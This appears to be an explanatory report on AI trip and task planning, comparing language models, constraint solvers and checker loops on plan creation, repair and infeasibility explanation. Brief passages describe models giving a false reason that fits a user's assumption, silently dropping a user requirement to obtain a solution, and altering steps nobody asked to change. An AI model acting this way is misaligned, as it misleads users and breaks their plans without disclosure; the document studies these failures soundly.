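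| Step | Original plan | Constraint network's update | A faulty rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train to the coast | 9:00–10:00 | 9:00–10:00 | 9:00–10:00 |
| Castle | 10:15–11:45 | 10:15–11:45 | 11:00–12:30 |
| Lunch | 12:00–13:00 | 12:45–13:45 | 12:45–13:45 |
| Boat trip | 14:00–15:30 | 14:45–16:15 | 14:00–15:30 |
| Train home | 16:00–17:00 | 16:15–17:15 | 16:00–17:00 |

A simple temporal network like MAPGEN's would work backwards from 17:00. The boat trip must start by 15:30, so lunch must end by 14:30 and start by 13:30, which allows the new lunch time of 12:45. Working forwards from that lunch, the boat can't leave before 14:45 or return before 16:15, so the train has to wait until 16:15. If the program also uses minimal perturbation, it moves the boat by 45 minutes and the train by 15, and leaves the first two steps unchanged.

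If the user moved lunch to 14:00, the boat trip would end at 17:30, half an hour too late for the last permitted train. The network could return a nogood containing the new lunch time, the hour's wait, the lengths of lunch and the boat trip, and the train deadline.

The faulty rewrite is invented, but it contains two mistakes a model could easily make. First, the boat still leaves at 14:00. Lunch ends at 13:45, so nothing overlaps, and the plan looks fine to anyone who has forgotten about the seasickness. Second, the rewrite moves the castle visit to close a gap before lunch, although nobody asked for that change. A better rewrite might correct the boat's departure time but leave the train's unchanged, so the train would leave 15 minutes before the boat returned.

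A strong current model with both rules in front of it would probably get this right. The job is harder if the user mentioned seasickness an hour ago in another conversation, or if the plan is much longer. Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, gives a formula for how many actions need rechecking, on average, when one action chosen at random fails:

1 + *R*/*n*,

where *n* is the number of actions and *R* is the number of pairs in which one action depends on the other, directly or through a chain. Five steps in a single chain have ten such pairs, so the average is three. Moving lunch also affects three steps: lunch, the boat and the train home. A single chain of 20 steps gives an average of 10.5, but four separate chains of five steps still give only three.

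### LLM-Modulo: the model proposes and other programs check

One solution is to let the model write the plan and have separate programs check it. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) argued that the models of the time mostly retrieved something resembling a plan instead of working one out. A model took about the same time to produce each word, however hard the problem was. When researchers disguised the names of actions and objects, which makes no difference to a conventional planner, the models' scores fell sharply. The models also judged their own answers poorly. When GPT-4 criticised its own solutions to a colouring puzzle, its results got worse, because it failed to recognise correct solutions and moved on to wrong ones.

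But the models were good at suggesting plausible plans on almost any subject, and at converting text from one format to another. The proposed framework, LLM-Modulo, uses them for these jobs in a loop:

1. The model proposes a plan.
2. Translators, which can also be language models, convert the plan into the format that each checker needs.
3. Some checkers test hard requirements, such as timing or budget. Others judge style or preferences.
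4. If every hard checker accepts the plan, the loop ends.
5. Otherwise, a controller combines the checkers' complaints into a new prompt, and the model tries again.

A checker's feedback can be as brief as "try again", or it can list every fault and suggest repairs. In the trip example, a timing checker would report that the boat leaves 15 minutes after lunch instead of an hour. It would not flag the new time for the castle, because a later visit breaks no rule. To protect the rest of the plan, someone would have to add a checker that compares the new version with the old one.

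The framework asks people to help describe the subject and clarify each problem, but leaves them out of the repeated checking because it would take too much of their time. In their 248-person experiment, He and colleagues had participants do the checking and found them unreliable at it.

The early results, from models now long out of date, were encouraging, at least compared with what those models could do alone. GPT-4 alone produced a valid plan only about 12% of the time on average. When VAL, a program that checks formal plans, reported the faults back to it, its success rate rose to 82% on block-stacking problems within 15 rounds and to 70% on logistics problems, but reached only about 10% when the researchers disguised the names. On a set of travel-planning tasks, GPT-3.5-Turbo had succeeded only 0.7% of the time with the best earlier methods. Checkers improved on such baselines about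 sixfold, which would still mean a success rate of only about 4%.

### Objections to the checking loop

Kambhampati and colleagues concede that, on problems it can solve, a conventional planner can use orders of magnitude less computation than a loop containing a language model. They defend the loop because a planner accepts only problems that its formal language can express, whereas a checker can cover almost anything. They point to planning for the Mars rovers, in which people and programs each approved the plan from their own perspective. The argument is good for planning a whole holiday, where taste, money and opening hours all matter, but weaker for timing the boat and the train, since a small network finds the right times immediately.

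The loop guarantees only that any plan it returns satisfies the hard checkers. The model may never propose such a plan, and the checkers can test only what they receive. *Grading the Graders* (2026) describes a checker that passed all 42 of its own tests but failed in use, because the model it was checking gave it the wrong subproblems and it never received the final answer. If a model leaves out the seasickness rule when it translates the trip, even an accurate timing checker will approve the 14:00 boat.

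### How well current models plan

Some language models can now plan. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave models 360 new problems of eight types, based on a recent planning competition. The problems were written in PDDL, a standard language for describing actions and goals. Each model had one attempt at each problem, without tools, and VAL checked the plans. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 problems, the best conventional planner solved 234, GPT-5 solved 205, and GPT-3.5 solved none. With every meaningful name replaced by a random string, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231.

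The old argument about time per word is also much weaker now, because newer models can write out long reasoning before they answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much more reasoning for the disguised problems.

The totals hide large differences between types of problem. Each type in the table had 45 problems.

| Problem | Solved by the best planner for that type | Solved by Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Serve sandwiches to children, some with allergies | 31 | 44 |
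| Collect spanners and tighten nuts | 38 | 45 |
| Deliver packages by vehicle | 33 | 30 |
| Coordinate planetary rovers | 34 | 16 |

A strong model can often replace a separate planner when someone has already described the problem completely and formally, but whether a planner helps seems to depend on the model. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97% of an easier set of problems with or without a formal planning system attached. The same system greatly improved the results of GPT-5.4, which then solved every problem in three of the four groups. It also raised the smaller GPT-5 mini's success rate from 77% to 92%.

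Even the best model in the comparison failed on 115 of the 360 problems, so its plans are still worth checking. A conventional planner that fails normally returns nothing, but a language model may return an invalid plan that looks valid. A program like VAL can detect such plans with very little computation. Where conventional planners work, they also need less computing power. They solved some of the problems in seconds on a single processor, while the models needed large clusters of specialised chips.

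Corrêa and colleagues did not test problems that involved timing rules or numerical quantities, or that required the best possible plan. They also asked only for new plans, not for changes to existing ones. Stronger models have appeared since, so the scores probably understate what is now possible. But they are only indirect evidence of how well a model can edit an existing plan, such as when a user wants to move lunch.

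### How well they change an existing plan

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Replan, Repair, or Edit?*, tested revision directly. They took itineraries that a traveller had supposedly accepted and cancelled flights, hotels or attractions. They then compared three ways of repairing the damage:

- A language model extracted the traveller's requirements, and the solver Z3 built a new itinerary.
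- A repair program without a language model replaced the affected part of the plan, and a larger part if that failed.
- A language model edited the itinerary directly by adding, replacing or deleting items, with a limited number of corrections.

For methods that used a language model, the table gives results with Gemini 3.8 Flash. After one cancellation, 125 of the 500 cases had no valid repair, and recognising this counted as success.

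| Method | Success, one cancellation | Success, two or three | Itinerary kept, one | Itinerary kept, two or three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model and solver | 97% | 93% | 65% | 57% |
| Repair program | 97% | 89% | 93% | 87% |
| Direct editing by the model | 88% | 67% | 93% | 86% |

The percentages of the itinerary kept cover only successful repairs. The solver replaced so much because Yuan and colleagues did not give it the goal of staying close to the old itinerary. Solvers can be given that goal, as MAPGEN's search was through its reference schedule. Direct editing kept nearly everything when it worked, but it often failed when several things went wrong at once. After three simultaneous cancellations, it succeeded in 19 of 50 cases, compared with 46 for the solver.

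Replacing Gemini with DeepSeek V4 Flash cut the solver method's success after one cancellation from 97% to 85%, and the method recognised only 68% of the impossible cases instead of all of them. The solver and its rules were the same, so the difference probably came mostly from how the two models extracted the requirements. Adding a solver therefore moves part of the risk from planning to extracting the requirements. All the language models in the test were fast, cheaper versions, and stronger ones might do better at both tasks.

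When a new plan may contain new mistakes, the user has a reason to keep steps she has already checked, even if writing a new plan after every edit would be easy. Tewari's model implies that if replanning takes no time or effort, the only reason to keep an old plan is that others rely on it, for instance because they have approved it or arranged their own work around it. But the basic version of the model assumes that replanning produces the best plan available.

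Repeated rewriting makes such mistakes more likely. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) paired each editing instruction with its reverse, such as splitting an accounting ledger into several files and then merging them again. A perfect model would return the original document. The three best models preserved 94–97% of the content after one pair, but only about 75% on average after ten pairs, or 20 edits. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which beat the conventional planners in the comparison by Corrêa and colleagues, preserved 81% after ten pairs, so a model that plans well can evidently still lose content it should have kept.

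These edits reorganised whole documents, with irrelevant files alongside, so a few small changes to a trip should lose far less than 25%. Four of the models did slightly worse when given basic tools for handling files and running code, though better tools might have helped. The safest course is to keep the model away from text that doesn't need to change. AMBIPOM, a program by He and colleagues, does this for edits that users make by hand, applying them without calling the model.

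A system can also store some of the rules beside the text. *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner* (2026) describes a program that classifies a requested change as one of time, place, money or preference, and checks it against the budget and schedule. If a change affects the whole trip, as a shorter stay does, the program updates everything that depends on it. Some changes affect much more of the plan than others. *HiMAP-Travel* (2026) describes a test in which users add requirements in later turns. A preferred type of room usually affects only a few choices, while a smaller budget can force changes on every day of the trip.

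### Asking a solver why a request is impossible

When MAPGEN refused a request, its nogoods (sets of conflicting constraints) were usually too long for the user to see why. Several recent systems use a solver to find the conflict and a language model to describe it in ordinary sentences. *OptiChat* (2025) reports that such a system took under a minute to explain why a mathematical model had no solution, while experts took 23 to 55 minutes.

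*Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student's six-semester degree plan that begins in autumn. The student asks why an introductory programming course can't be in semester 4. Two more advanced courses require it and run only in spring, so the student couldn't take either before semester 6. A compulsory operating systems course requires one of those two and runs only in autumn, so it would fall in semester 7, after the plan ends. The solver finds the minimal set of conflicting constraints, and the program arranges them in a graph that links related ones. The language model then writes the explanation from the graph.

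When an unaided model was asked a similar question, why the introductory course wasn't in semester 3, it answered that putting the course there would violate the prerequisite rules. In fact, semester 3 was possible and just as good. The model's answer gave a false reason that fit the question's assumption that something ruled out semester 3, whereas the solver would have found no conflict.

GPT-4o mentioned 84% of the relevant reasons in explanations of degree plans and 85% in explanations of project schedules when given the graph, compared with 64% and 69% when given a plain list of the same constraints. Missing reasons matter because relaxing any one constraint in a minimal conflict removes that conflict. An explanation that omits the autumn-only rule therefore also omits a possible solution, asking the university for an exception. The explanations were still hard to read, and those about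 degree plans required almost 21 years of education to read comfortably, according to a standard formula.

In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) tested explanations on people. Their program computes the smallest sets of goals that can't all be met, and the smallest sets that the user could give up to resolve every conflict. A language model translates the user's question for the program and puts the program's answer into words. A parent who asks how to find time to cook dinner might learn that she would have to cancel the children's sports match. MAPGEN's users had wanted answers to trade-off questions like this one.

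In the study, 131 people planned a family's afternoon by choosing among 19 goals, each worth points. About half could ask questions in their own words, and the rest chose from fixed questions and received standard answers. People who could use their own words found the explanations significantly more helpful, but their plans scored only slightly higher, averaging 20.8 out of a possible 27 points compared with 20.5 for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. In a sample of 100 questions, the model translated 91 correctly. The researchers did not measure how accurately it summarised the answers, which is a serious gap because users would struggle to detect a fluent but wrong summary.

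These systems meet much of the need for explanations, since they can answer the right kinds of question in readable language. They have not yet been shown to help people make better plans, and some of the practical difficulties that MAPGEN's developers faced remain. The 19 goals alone produced 224 minimal conflicts, and the researchers calculated them all before the study so that people would not have to wait. A rover team, whose goals change every sol, would have to fit that calculation into the planning shift. Another difficulty is choosing which change to recommend when goals conflict. *Multi-Objective Infeasibility Diagnosis for Routing Problems Using Large Language Models* (2025) criticises most existing methods for seeking the smallest change that makes a problem solvable while overlooking what the user would prefer.

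When a language model has also written the formal version of the problem, an apparent conflict may be a translation mistake. *ORPilot* (2026) describes a tool that responds to every such conflict by asking the model to revise its formal version and try again. This is sensible if the model wrote "two hours" where the user said one. But if the user's requirements really do conflict, the model might drop one of them to get a solution. *ORPilot* therefore proposes first deciding whether the conflict is real or a translation mistake, and explaining it to the user if it is real. Without that step, a user who asked for lunch at 14:00 might receive a plan that has no conflicts but puts her on the boat straight after eating.
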